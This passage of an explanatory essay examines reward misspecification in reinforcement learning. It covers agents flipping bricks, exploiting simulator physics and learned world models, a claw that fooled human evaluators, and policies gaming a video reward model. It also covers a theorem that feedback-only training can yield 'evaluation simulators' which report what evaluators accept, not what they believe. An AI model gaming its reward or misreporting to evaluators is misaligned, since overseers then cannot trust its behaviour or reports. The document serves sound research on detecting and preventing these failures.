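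"Height" is not on this list. The stored position belongs to one point of the object, its origin, which whoever built the model chose. To find the height of any other point, the code calculates

$$h = p_z + (R\,r)_z$$

where $p$ is the position of the origin, $R$ is the rotation given by the four orientation numbers, $r$ is the location of the chosen point in the object's own coordinates, and $z$ marks the vertical component. Someone has to choose $r$ and decide whether to measure from the floor or the table. If the reward depends on a yes-or-no condition such as "lifted", someone also has to choose a threshold. "Contact" needs similar choices. A foot that presses on the floor with half a newton is in contact if the code accepts any force, but not if it requires at least one newton.

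### The wrong point on a brick

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. When they rewarded only the finished stack, the agent learned nothing, because random movements almost never produce one. They added smaller rewards for earlier steps, 0.125 for bringing the fingers close to the brick and 0.25 for grasping it, compared with 1 for the stack. They counted the brick as grasped when it was at least 3 cm above the table, assuming that only the arm could keep it there.

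With one version of the reward, the agent simply flipped the brick over. Popov and colleagues explain that the code had used the wrong reference point on the brick. DeepMind identifies the point as the brick's bottom face, which is on top when the brick is upside down. Suppose the brick is 4 cm tall and 7 cm long. Its "height" in centimetres then depends on the chosen point:

| Position of the brick | Centre of the bottom face | Centre of the brick | Lowest point |
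|---|---|---|---|
| Right way up on the table | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Upside down on the table | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Standing on one end | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Right way up, lifted 3 cm | 3 | 5 | 3 |

With a 3 cm threshold, only the height of the lowest point distinguishes the lifted brick from all three bricks on the table. Using the height of the brick's centre would have stopped the flip, but the agent could then have earned the reward by standing the brick on end.

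A reader asked why the agent hadn't put the brick upside down on top of the other one, which would have raised the bottom face even further. Krakovna answered in *Specification gaming* that the reward was a fixed amount for passing 3 cm, so the harder manoeuvre would have earned no extra reward.

As in the CoastRunners case, the test is to ask the designer what value the variable should have had. If a brick is lying upside down on the table, the designer would say its height above the table is zero, but the code had more than 3 cm. This is a reference failure because "the height of the brick" referred to the height of one of its faces. The reaction of Popov and colleagues supports this reading, even though the code measured the bottom face perfectly and DeepMind describes the flip as achieving the stated objective. They wanted to know whether the arm was holding the brick, and they called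 the reference point wrong, as a designer would if a variable held the wrong quantity.

The same project also produced a failure of the other kind. Some agents grasped the brick but did not stack it, because they would have stopped receiving the grasping reward before they received the stacking reward. The variable correctly recorded a grasp, so the problem was how the rewards were combined.

To prevent the flip, Krakovna and her coauthors suggest also requiring that the top face be above the bottom face, and that the bottom face line up with the top of the other brick. Popov and colleagues eliminated the need for the grasping reward by starting each attempt at a random point along a successful one. The agent often began close to a finished stack, so a reward for the stack alone was enough.

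### A humanoid that moved on its hips

A variable can also be right while an assumption about it fails. Batra, Fontaine and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning*, looked for many different ways for a simulated humanoid to move forward quickly. They sorted policies by the share of time that each foot spends on the ground,

$$m_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\delta_i(s_t)$$

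where $T$ is the number of time steps and $\delta_i$ is 1 if foot $i$ is touching the ground and 0 otherwise. For each combination of values, their method keeps the best policy it finds. One fast policy jumps, with the left foot on the ground 30 percent of the time and the right foot 22 percent.

A trial in this kind of task normally ends when the robot's torso drops below a set height. Batra and colleagues told Dharna and colleagues that they had removed this cutoff to see what would happen. They had assumed that no policy could score zero for foot contact, since a robot that never puts a foot down can't walk. The robot immediately fell over and learned to move on its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air and keeping contact near zero for both feet.

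Both values were correct in the sense the designers intended, since the feet were off the ground and the robot was moving forward. So this was not a reference failure. The designers had assumed, without stating it, that the robot needed its feet to move forward, and the cutoff had kept that assumption true. Restoring the cutoff would rule out the behaviour, but "upright" would then mean that one point on the torso is above a threshold, and that measure is open to the same mistakes as the height of the brick.

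The verdict would change if someone had labelled the robot's speed "walking speed", because the designer would say the robot wasn't walking. Batra and colleagues were looking for unusual movements, so for them what the robot did may not have been a failure of any kind.

### Hide-and-seek with imperfect physics

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with boxes, ramps and walls. At each step, the hiders received a reward of 1 if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Neither team received a reward during the first 40 percent of the game, when the seekers couldn't move and the hiders could prepare.

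In an early version, the space had no boundary. Dharna and colleagues report that the hiders learned to grab a wall and run backward with it forever, staying out of sight behind it. The designers enclosed the space and added a penalty of 10 for going too far outside an 18-metre square.

The hiders then learned to build shelters out of boxes, and to lock the ramps in place far away so that the seekers couldn't use them to climb in. After 380 million games, the seekers learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. A person standing on a box can't move it by pushing steadily against it, because the box pushes back on the person just as hard. The simulated agents, however, moved by applying a force to themselves, whether or not they were on the ground. If an agent of mass $m_a$ grips a box of mass $m_b$ beneath it and moves with force $F$, their shared acceleration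 $a$ satisfies

$$\text{in a real room: } (m_a + m_b)\,a = F - F = 0 \qquad\quad \text{in the simulation: } (m_a + m_b)\,a = F - f$$

where $f$ is the friction between the box and the floor. Dharna and colleagues describe this as a bug in the physics simulator. Baker and colleagues trace it to the movement action they had given the agents, so a different action could have prevented it even with the same physics engine.

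The hiders found that if they pushed a ramp into a corner of the play area at just the right angle, it went through the wall and the seekers could no longer reach it. This flaw arises because physics engines of this kind let objects overlap slightly and push them apart with a limited force, so simulated walls are only approximately solid.

The hiders learned to counter box riding by locking the unused boxes before building a shelter. Small teams often ran out of time to do this. Teams of two locked 25 percent more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36 percent more. Baker and colleagues left the general problem of unwanted exploits to future research. OpenAI's *Emergent tool use* adds that agents quite often exploit an environment or its physics in ways nobody intended.

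When a seeker rides a box into a shelter and sees a hider, the hider really is in view, so the reward refers to the right thing. It is less clear whether the variable for the box's position is correct. If the simulation is supposed to represent a real room, the designer would say that the box should have stayed where it was and the variable is wrong, but if it is a game with its own rules, the box is wherever the game puts it. Baker and colleagues describe the simulator as high-fidelity and the exploits as inaccuracies, which favours the first interpretation.

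### Surviving in a predicted game

The physics engine in hide-and-seek followed rules that people had written. In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber instead trained a controller inside a neural network that had learned to predict a computer game. The game was a version of Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player, and the reward is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). They recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained the network to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player would die. The controller then practised only on these predictions.

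In early experiments, the controller learned to move in ways that stopped the monsters in the network's predictions from shooting. When a fireball began to form, the controller's movements made it disappear, which is impossible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller also had access to the network's internal state, so it could search efficiently for situations in which the predictions were wrong.

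Their remedy was to make the predictions more random. They call the setting that controls this the temperature, although it has nothing to do with heat. They trained controllers at several settings and tested each one in the real game:

| Randomness setting | Average steps survived in the predicted game | Average steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
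| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play survives for 210 steps on average. At a setting of 1.15, the controller comfortably passed the 750 steps needed to count as solving the task, although its results varied widely. Finding a good setting required testing in the real game, because choosing by the score in the predicted game would have led to 0.10, which does slightly worse than random play.

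Suppose that after 1,000 predicted steps the variable shows that the player is alive. The designer, who wanted to know about survival in Doom, would say that the player should be dead by now. A single wrong prediction could be an ordinary mistake about the right quantity, but this is a reference failure because training raised the score by finding situations in which the network was wrong. It increased predicted survival, much as a robot that warms a thermometer's bead increases only the reading. At the 0.10 setting, the controller didn't have to exploit anything, because the predicted monsters failed to shoot whatever it did. That case is closer to the thermostat above the radiator.

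### How common are these failures?

*AI Finds A Way*, the August 2026 collection by Dharna and colleagues, is the most recent record of such cases. It contains 26 cases from the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are new accounts by the scientists involved, and the rest come from interviews and publications, with some details checked with the researchers. The collection is therefore good evidence of what happened and of what the designers had expected, which is just as useful for diagnosing reference failure.

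The collection divides these cases by whether the flaw was in the reward or in the environment, though Dharna and colleagues say the boundary is fuzzy. The hiders who ran away could have gone in either group, because the designers changed both the reward and the space. This division is different from the one between a wrong referent and a badly chosen goal. The brick and CoastRunners both had flawed rewards, but only the brick's variable held the wrong quantity.

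Dharna and colleagues conclude that unexpected behaviour is commonplace in modern AI. That may be true, but their collection can't show how common it is, because they chose cases that were surprising and nobody counted the training runs in which nothing strange happened. Adding more cases wouldn't help without that count, which is also missing for the roughly 60 examples DeepMind had gathered by 2020. Such collections don't necessarily exaggerate the problem, because they also leave out failures that nobody noticed.

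### One humanoid, four layers

Some failures are easy to miss because they improve the results. Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, traced the training of a simulated humanoid, 1.91 m tall, through four stages and about 13,500 rounds of updates. Bora argues that the reward is only one of four layers at which a number can come apart from what it stands for. The others are the curriculum, which makes a task harder as the robot improves, the measurements of how well the robot performs, and the target motions it has to copy. (Bora calls these reference motions, in a sense unrelated to the reference of words.)

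| Layer | What the numbers showed | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 85 percent of the velocity reward still available at a drift of 0.2 m/s | Crept forward when told to stand still |
| Reward | Falls down to 2.8 percent, from 5.3 percent for the corrected policy | Kept its waist twisted to the 45° limit |
| Curriculum | Average joint error of 0.06–0.07 radians, well below the limit of 0.25 | Missed the target angle of the lifting hip by about 1.03 radians, or 59° |
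| Measurement | Foot height at 61–69 percent of its target | Did not lift the foot once random noise was off |
| Measurement | 88 percent fell after a 0.5 m/s push from one side, 50 percent after a 2 m/s push | With random timing, 3 and 47 percent fell while walking, averaged over four directions |
| Target motion | Seven changes each affected the quantity they were aimed at | Still did not stand on one leg |

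The same mistake was made with the robot's foot as with the brick. The code measured "foot height" as the height of the foot's centre of mass. Training adds random noise to a robot's movements so that it tries new things, and here the noise at the ankle was about 40°. This tipped the foot onto its toe and raised its centre of mass, even though the foot was still carrying about 360 newtons, roughly half the robot's weight. A designer would have said that the foot had not left the ground. Bora fixed this by measuring without the noise and counting height only while the force on the foot was below 1 newton.

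The push test also measured the wrong quantity, although no training process had exploited the error. All the simulated robots restarted together and were pushed after the same delay, so the push caught them at the same point in their stride. The test therefore measured the fall rate at that point, but Bora wanted the average over the whole stride. Testing more robots would have made the measurement more precise without correcting this error. When Bora pushed each robot at a random time within a one-second window, stronger pushes consistently caused more falls, and an apparent difference between left and right pushes disappeared.

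The curriculum hid the hip's error by averaging it over ten joints and the whole motion. If the hip was off target for about 30 percent of the time, its error added only $0.3 \times 1.03 / 10 \approx 0.03$ radians to the average. With every other joint perfect, the hip could have missed by more than a full turn and still passed. The curriculum made the task harder at every check, seven times in a row. It computed the average correctly, but if the designer meant "tracking error" to be the error in lifting the leg, the average was the wrong number and this was a reference failure. Bora replaced it with the largest error in any joint that the motion uses, and also required the foot to come off the ground.

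The two reward problems look more like badly chosen goals, because the speeds and falls were recorded correctly. The velocity reward was proportional to $e^{-v^2/\sigma^2}$, where $v$ is the drift speed and $\sigma$ was 0.5 m/s. This curve is almost flat near zero, so a drift of 0.05 m/s reduces the reward by only 1 percent, and even a slight gain in balance from stepping forward can outweigh that loss. Adding a penalty proportional to speed cut the drift to 0.01–0.04 m/s. The waist had settled at its limit because Bora had removed the penalty for twisting it, following a setup meant for a robot that turns at the hips. In the final version, the robot receives a commanded waist angle and a reward for matching it.

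The target motion failed for a simpler reason. In the lifted pose, the robot's centre of mass was 21 cm to the side of its supporting foot, so it would have toppled over. The instruction referred to a definite pose, but the robot couldn't hold it, so no change to the reward could have helped. Leaning the supporting leg by 20° reduced the distance to 2 cm. When Bora sent the corrected motion directly to the joints, the lifted foot stayed clear of the ground throughout.

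Bora's results come from a single training run in simulation, so they don't give a failure rate either. But they show that several failures can occur in one project and that the usual statistics can hide them or even improve because of them. Bora could find the errors partly because the simulator supplied every contact force and joint angle, which a real robot would need sensors to measure. Popov and colleagues noted that even locating the two bricks outside the simulator would take extra equipment, and they had begun training their agents from camera images instead.

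## Goals scored from camera images and human judgement

A simulator stores a brick's position, but outside the simulator someone has to measure it. Designers often have people or a trained network score a robot from camera images instead. The reward then depends on how the scene looks, which the agent may be able to change without changing what the designer cares about.

### A claw that seemed to grasp

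In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues let people define a goal by comparing pairs of short clips. A person picks the clip that comes closer to the goal, and a program looks for the reward function that best explains the choices, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The agent trains on this learned reward model, and the person judges new clips as the agent's behaviour improves. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour, and nobody had to define "backflip" in terms of joint angles. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, but it produced a less elegant flip.

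In another task, a robot had to grasp an object. It learned to hold its claw in the camera's line of sight, in front of the object, which looked like a grasp on screen even though the claw was empty. Dharna and colleagues trace this to the evaluators' single viewpoint. A camera with focal length $f$ projects a point at horizontal position $X$, height $Y$ and distance $Z$ to the image position

$$(x, y) = \left(\frac{fX}{Z},\ \frac{fY}{Z}\right)$$

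so all the points along one line of sight land in the same place. A claw half a metre from the lens can cover an object a metre away, and the main clue that they aren't touching is that the claw looks too large.

The score was high, although an evaluator who knew where the claw was would have said that it held nothing. The score therefore referred to how a grasp looked from one camera. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. This was enough because the evaluators knew what grasping was and lacked only information about distance.

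### The wrong drawer

People can't judge every attempt when training takes thousands, so researchers have built reward models that score robot videos for many tasks. Robometer takes eight frames and an instruction and estimates the probability that the robot succeeded. RoboReward-8B rates the attempt from 1 to 5. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested what a robot learns when it trains on such scores.

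The instruction was "open the middle drawer", and the drawer above it was already partly open. The robot succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. If it failed but pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out, the attempt counted as a wrong-object failure. The starting policy, trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2 percent of attempts and made this mistake in 14.1 percent. Each training run then used 5,040 attempts. For comparison, some runs used the simulator's record of how far the middle drawer had opened, which Luo and colleagues call completion.

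| Reward used in training | Change in success (percentage points) | Change in wrong-object failures (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The Robometer and completion figures average five runs each, and the other two rows average three. Every Robometer run increased both outcomes. With three more runs each, Robometer still produced 8.3 points more wrong-object failures than completion. The task, starting policy and training method were the same, so the reward must have caused the difference.

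The published recipe penalizes the robot for each step, rewards it for predicted progress, and ends the attempt once Robometer's success probability passes 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, 73 percent of successes and 89 percent of wrong-object failures reached this cutoff.

The mistake carried over to a real robot when Luo and colleagues tested simulation-trained policies on a physical arm, with 120 trials for each condition. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3 percent of trials, the completion policies in 10.0 percent and the Robometer policies in 24.2 percent. The 14.2-point difference between the two trained groups had a 95 percent interval from about 4 to 25 points. Success rose from 10.8 percent to 17.5 percent with Robometer and 20.0 percent with completion, but there were too few trials to be confident that Robometer training had improved it.

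### An accurate reward model that misses the mistake

A designer might try to catch this by testing Robometer before using it. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On 512 attempts by the starting policy, Robometer's AUROC was a seemingly good 0.850. When the comparison included only successes and wrong-object failures, it was 0.539, barely better than guessing.

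The overall figure hides this because wrong-object failures were only 72 of the 424 failures. In most of the others the robot achieved little, and Robometer separated those from successes with an AUROC of 0.914. The overall figure is the weighted average of the two:

$$\frac{72}{424}\times 0.539 + \frac{352}{424}\times 0.914 \approx 0.850$$

In a second study, with a different drawer layout and starting policy, Robometer scored wrong-object failures above successes more often than not. The AUROC for distinguishing successes from these failures was 0.372, while the overall AUROC was 0.813.

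To find out whether the wording of the instruction mattered, Luo and colleagues scored 3,584 attempts again with the instruction changed and the frames left alone:

| Instruction given to Robometer | Average score when the robot opened the middle drawer | Average score when it opened the upper drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| "open the middle drawer" | 0.679 | 0.619 |
| "open the top drawer" | 0.747 | 0.602 |
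| "pick up the cup" | 0.012 | 0.017 |

Robometer's score depends heavily on the kind of task but hardly at all on which drawer the instruction names. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, opening the middle one still scored higher. RoboReward-8B made the same error. This is the qua problem again, because an opened middle drawer is also an opened drawer, and the scores follow the broader description. The number that the robot learns to increase therefore doesn't refer to the middle drawer, even though the designer's phrase "the middle drawer" does.

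Unlike in the claw case, the frames plainly show which drawer is open, so white lines or a second camera would not help the reward model.

### Why training made the mistake more common

Robometer gave successes a slightly higher average score than wrong-object failures, 0.64 against 0.61, so one might expect training to favour successes. Luo and colleagues explain why both increased, using a standard model of training in which the policy seeks a high reward but pays a penalty for moving away from where it started. If $\pi_0(\tau)$ is the probability that the starting policy produces the attempt $\tau$, and $r(\tau)$ is the score, the new policy $\pi$ maximises

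$$\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\,r(\tau) \;-\; \beta \sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\ln\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which de Blanc used to compare models, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one attempt to another can't help, so $r(\tau) - \beta\ln\big(\pi(\tau)/\pi_0(\tau)\big)$ must be the same for every attempt. Therefore

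$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

Adding up the attempts with a given outcome $c$ gives that outcome's new share. When $\beta$ is large, so that training changes the policy only slightly, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$ and

$$p_{\text{new}}(c) \approx p_0(c)\left(1 + \frac{\bar r_c - \bar r}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\bar r_c$ is the outcome's average score and $\bar r$ is the average over all attempts. An outcome becomes more common if it scores above the average of the outcomes it competes with. It doesn't have to outscore success. The average over all drawer attempts was only 0.32, so wrong-object failures at 0.61 were well above it.

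In this example with invented numbers, every attempt with the same outcome gets the same score. The average score at the start is 0.27.

| Outcome | Score | Share at the start | Share with $\beta = 0.5$ | Share with $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 0.7 | 20% | 40.6% | 83.8% |
| Wrong drawer | 0.6 | 10% | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Neither | 0.1 | 70% | 42.8% | 0.7% |

With $\beta = 0.5$, both drawers account for a larger share of attempts, because fewer attempts achieve nothing. With $\beta = 0.1$, few of those failed attempts are left, so any increase in one drawer's share comes mainly from the other's, and the wrong drawer's share starts to fall.

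If we swap the scores so that the wrong drawer gets 0.7 and the right one 0.6, success still rises at first, to 34.5 percent with $\beta = 0.5$ and 42 percent with $\beta = 0.1$. But with $\beta = 0.05$ it falls back to 21 percent, and the wrong drawer accounts for the other 79 percent. Something similar happened when Luo and colleagues froze the robot's policy and trained only a small program that chose among 24 fixed noise patterns to feed into it. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54.

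The model is only approximate for the main experiments, because reweighting old attempts can't produce new behaviour. The researchers reweighted the starting policy's attempts until the average score had risen as much as it did in training. The model then predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. The actual increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points, so the model was close on success but underestimated wrong-object failures.

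### Predicting the mistake before training

The rule uses only the starting policy's attempts, so one can apply it before training. Luo and colleagues tried it on a second task, in which a robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block. The decoy was another cube, either nearly the same red or plain blue. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy competed directly with stacking the target. Robometer gave higher scores when the robot took the cube from the second of the two positions, whichever cube was there.

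| Position of the red cube | Decoy | Prediction for wrong-object stacks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nearly red | Rise | 20% | 69% |
| Second | Nearly red | No rise | 18% | 0% |
| First | Nearly red or blue | No rise | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions were right. With the blue decoy, the score depended more on the cube than on its position. The policy chose one position for both decoys, and on balance the scores favoured the red cube's position.

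The first two rows differ only in that the cubes are swapped. In the second, training against Robometer raised success to 88 percent and eliminated wrong stacks. But with the near-red decoy, position affected the score more than the choice of cube did, so the robot learned to take the cube from the second position, which happened to hold the right one. A designer who had tested only the arrangement in the second row would have wrongly concluded that the reward referred to the red cube.

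Using the rule requires knowing which outcomes compete. In the second placement, the average score was 0.52 for decoy stacks and 0.34 for all attempts. Comparing wrong-object failures with all attempts, as in the drawer task, would have led Luo and colleagues to predict a rise that didn't happen. They avoided this error because they had noticed that the starting policy chose by position.

They recommend the rule as a check on any learned reward, and it gave the right answer in all nine of their main studies, seven of them before training. It needs 120 to 512 labelled attempts, which a person can label from video if there is no simulator. This is good evidence for the check, though all nine studies concerned the same kind of mistake on two tasks. The check also requires someone to think of the mistake first. If nobody had treated opening the upper drawer as a separate outcome, those attempts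 would have been counted with the other failures.

### Putting the other objects back

When a robot acts on the wrong object, its score comes from moving something the instruction doesn't name, so Luo and colleagues removed that movement from the frames Robometer scores. After each attempt, a program copies the simulator's state, returns every unnamed object to its starting position, and renders the eight frames again for Robometer to score. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer in its starting position.

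This lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while successes still averaged 0.61. Training on the re-rendered reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, almost the same changes as training on completion produced. In the stacking placement where Robometer had done worst, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19 to 82 percent. On the real robot, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 percent of trials.

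In one control, the final scene was rendered again without moving anything back. The problem remained on both tasks, so resetting the objects made the difference. A second control used a cruder rule that cancelled the reward whenever an unnamed object moved more than 1 mm. On the drawer task, the starting policy had nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes, and training with this rule cut successes to 25 out of 512 attempts.

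The method needs no labelled outcomes, but a person must specify which stored object is "the middle drawer". Robometer only has to judge whether a drawer is open. The method also needs a simulator that can reset the scene, so it can't score a robot that learns entirely in a real kitchen.

### Asking the system what it believes

A robot with its claw in front of the object may have enough information to work out that it is holding nothing. Perhaps its designers could train it to tell them. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training a capable system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about facts its trainers can't observe. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu introduced the problem in 2021. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem formally and proves a limit on what training can guarantee.

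They describe a situation with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which variables affect which, with special nodes for the agent's decisions and its reward. A variable is observable to someone if they have direct access to its value when they decide, and latent otherwise. In one example, a system receives reports of temperature, rainfall and wind and is asked whether the sun was shining. Its developers have the same reports but no measurement of sunshine. They can reward the answer they think is right, but the reward can't depend directly on the sunshine.

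An answer is truthful if it gives the variable's actual value. It is honest if it gives the value that the agent considers most likely. If $Y$ is the variable and $o$ is what the agent observes, the answer $y$ is honest when

$$\Pr_{\text{agent}}(Y = y \mid o) \;\ge\; \Pr_{\text{agent}}(Y = \hat y \mid o) \quad \text{for every other value } \hat y$$

A football referee who trusts a mistaken linesman can be honest without being truthful. Friedl and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, honesty and truthfulness coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations determine the answer. People may therefore be tempted to reward true answers and expect honesty to follow.

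But the agent gets its reward from an evaluator, who may be a person or a program, and the evaluator can reward only what it takes to be true. An agent could therefore learn to give whatever answer the evaluator would accept. Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an evaluation simulator. For the claw, the two kinds of agent would answer as follows:

| Situation | Evaluator's verdict | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
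|---|---|---|---|
| The claw holds the object | held | held | held |
| The claw is empty and the gap is visible | not held | not held | not held |
| The claw is empty but hides the gap | held | not held | held |

If the third situation occurs in training, the honest agent loses reward. The first theorem generalises this. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that earns the most reward in all training conditions is an evaluation simulator. Random slips don't have this effect, because if an evaluator presses the wrong button one time in ten, the agent's best guess about the verdict is still the truth.

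Robometer's bias towards cubes in the second position is a learnable mistake of this kind. The robot was stacking cubes rather than answering questions, but training still pushed it towards whatever the evaluator would accept.

### The impossibility theorem

The second theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, as would happen if only the first two situations came up. By this theorem, a training strategy that does not distinguish between agents that perform equally well in training may still produce an evaluation simulator if the evaluator would be wrong under some other conditions. The proof has four steps.

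1. Consider two goals. One is to give the correct answer, and the other is to give the evaluator's answer.
2. The evaluator is always right in training, so exactly the same behaviour is best for both goals there.
3. Take an agent that pursues the second goal under all conditions. It does as well as possible in training, so the strategy may produce it.
4. Under the conditions where the evaluator is wrong, this agent gives the evaluator's answer instead of the one it believes.

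The argument does not depend on the number of training examples, because the two goals would still be tied after a million more clips in which the gap is visible.

Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy that relies only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. They don't show that evaluation simulators are likely, and a designer could train an honest agent this way without being able to prove that the agent is honest.

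Much depends on the assumption of indifference. In the formal definition, a strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. If we accept that a strategy is indifferent between an honest agent and an evaluation simulator, the conclusion follows almost immediately. Real training is surely never indifferent, because networks learn some solutions more easily than others, but this would help only if developers knew that training favours honesty, and it may not. A reader of *Implications of automated ontology identification*, an earlier essay on the same problem, pointed out that a strong preference for simple reporters could rule out the honest one, which might have to translate from a very large and sophisticated model.

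The theorem also sets aside the hardest questions about reference by assuming that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables and that each question refers unambiguously to one of them. In the old house, Bob's model contains only an average of the air and wall temperatures, so if Alice asks for the air temperature, he has no belief about it to report. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that it's unclear what an honest answer would be in such a case. Their result shows that honesty isn't guaranteed even when the words in the question have determinate referents.

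### Extending a concept beyond the labelled cases

*Implications of automated ontology identification* covers the case the theorem leaves out, where a system's model may be organised differently from ours. An automated ontology identifier would find the part of a trained model that corresponds to a human concept, such as a diamond being in a vault, using only cases that people can label with certainty. The essay requires a guarantee that the resulting reporter will never say "yes" when the true answer is "no", and that it will correctly say "yes" in at least one case outside the range people could label.

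Together, these modest-sounding requirements seem to imply far too much. Suppose the reporter outputs "yes" for a new case. The first guarantee makes that answer certain, so we can add the case to the labelled ones and run the identifier again. The identifier must then settle at least one more case. If this could continue until no cases were left, we could answer every question about the diamond from a few easy labels, however strange the situation.

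The essay rejects that as unbelievable, because people often extend a concept according to what they want from it. Its example is a surgical robot that turns a dog into its exact mirror image. Every organ works, but the dog starves because its body can no longer use any food on Earth. A diamond turned into its mirror image is still a good diamond. Nothing in the labelled cases explains why the change matters for "healthy dog" and not for "diamond in the vault". The authors hoped to use this to prove that no such identifier could exist, but they didn't find a proof.

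Readers raised several objections to the argument. One showed that a program could keep improving forever and still leave some cases unsolved. Suppose a program classifies short essays correctly, and in each round it learns to ignore one more blank space at the end of a longer essay. It handles new cases in every round but never learns to classify a long essay with no blanks at the end. The authors accepted this and suggested requiring the identifier to solve a fixed share of the remaining cases in each round.

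The same reader offered a simpler argument against such identifiers. Two settings could have the same labelled cases, but the correct answer to some new case could be "yes" in one and "no" in the other. A reporter that must never wrongly say "yes" would have to say "no" in both. The authors replied that this would also prove ordinary learning impossible, since a set of labelled cats and dogs never fully determines what the labels mean. But ordinary learning tolerates some errors, which the first guarantee does not allow.

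Another reader doubted that a reporter could ever be 100 percent sure, and argued that a guarantee of 99 percent would not support repeated rounds. If each round had an independent 1 percent chance of adding a wrong label, a hundred rounds would have a 63 percent chance of adding at least one. *Implications of automated ontology identification* suggested training several reporters on different kinds of sensor and accepting only the cases where all of them answer "yes". That works if their errors are independent, but another reply pointed out that no two sets of sensor data are completely separate. Two thermometers that both absorb heat from the walls will show the same wrong air temperature.

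The most useful objection was that a reporter doesn't need to resolve every case. If someone takes the diamond apart and reassembles it atom by atom, the reporter can output "ambiguous", and a planner can choose a plan that leaves the diamond clearly in the vault. The authors answered that knowing when to output "ambiguous" also requires knowing what people value, as the mirror-image dog suggests. But another reader noted that there are probably many cases where the diamond is unambiguously in the vault and people can't tell. An honest reporter would be valuable even if it handled only those cases.

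### Routes that remain open

The theorem applies to training that depends only on behaviour, so developers could also use feedback from inside the network. Friedl and colleagues suggest getting this feedback with interpretability methods, which try to work out what a network's internal numbers represent. It is difficult to distinguish the agent's belief from something that merely correlates with it. In the finger experiments, a probe could read an object's drag from a network whose forecasts got the effect of drag backwards.

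Developers could also look for evidence that training tends to produce honest agents. Friedl and colleagues call for experiments on whether honesty learned on easy questions carries over to hard ones, and for test models with deliberately hidden knowledge. Such experiments could justify confidence, though not certainty, if the test questions include cases where the evaluator would be wrong and the experimenter knows the right answer.

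A third possibility is to give the evaluator better instruments, such as a second camera or a force sensor in the claw, so that it could detect an empty grasp and reward the honest answer. Astronomers similarly inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and the planet remained latent for them until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. Friedl and colleagues doubt that every fact of interest will ever be observable, but a designer who wants a robot to hold a brick needs to observe only a few.

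## Defining a quantity so that it can be measured

A better instrument helps only if someone has decided what it should measure. Metrology, the science of measurement, has well-developed rules for deciding this, because a bolt from one factory has to fit a nut from another. The rules come from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), where eight international organisations agree on a vocabulary and on how to state uncertainty.

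JCGM defines a measurand as the "quantity intended to be measured". By this definition, the measurand of the thermostat above the radiator is the temperature of the room, but the thermostat measures the temperature of the hot air around it. An earlier edition of the vocabulary defined a measurand as the "particular quantity subject to measurement". That was arguably the temperature of the hot air, in which case the thermostat was measuring its measurand. JCGM gives the example of someone who wants to know the length of a steel rod at 20 °C but measures it at 23 °C. A rod one metre long would be about 35 micrometres longer at the higher temperature, and one can calculate this difference and subtract it.

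At JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), members agreed to vote on a fourth edition of the *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*. The draft (ISO/IEC, 2026) treats a statement such as "$m$ = 0.1234 kg" as an equation between two individual quantities, the mass of a certain object and 0.1234 times the kilogram. By the same reasoning, "the room is at 20 °C" equates the room's temperature with 20 °C, and each side needs a referent. The definition of the measurand has to provide the referent for the room's temperature, and the definition of the unit provides the one for 20 °C.

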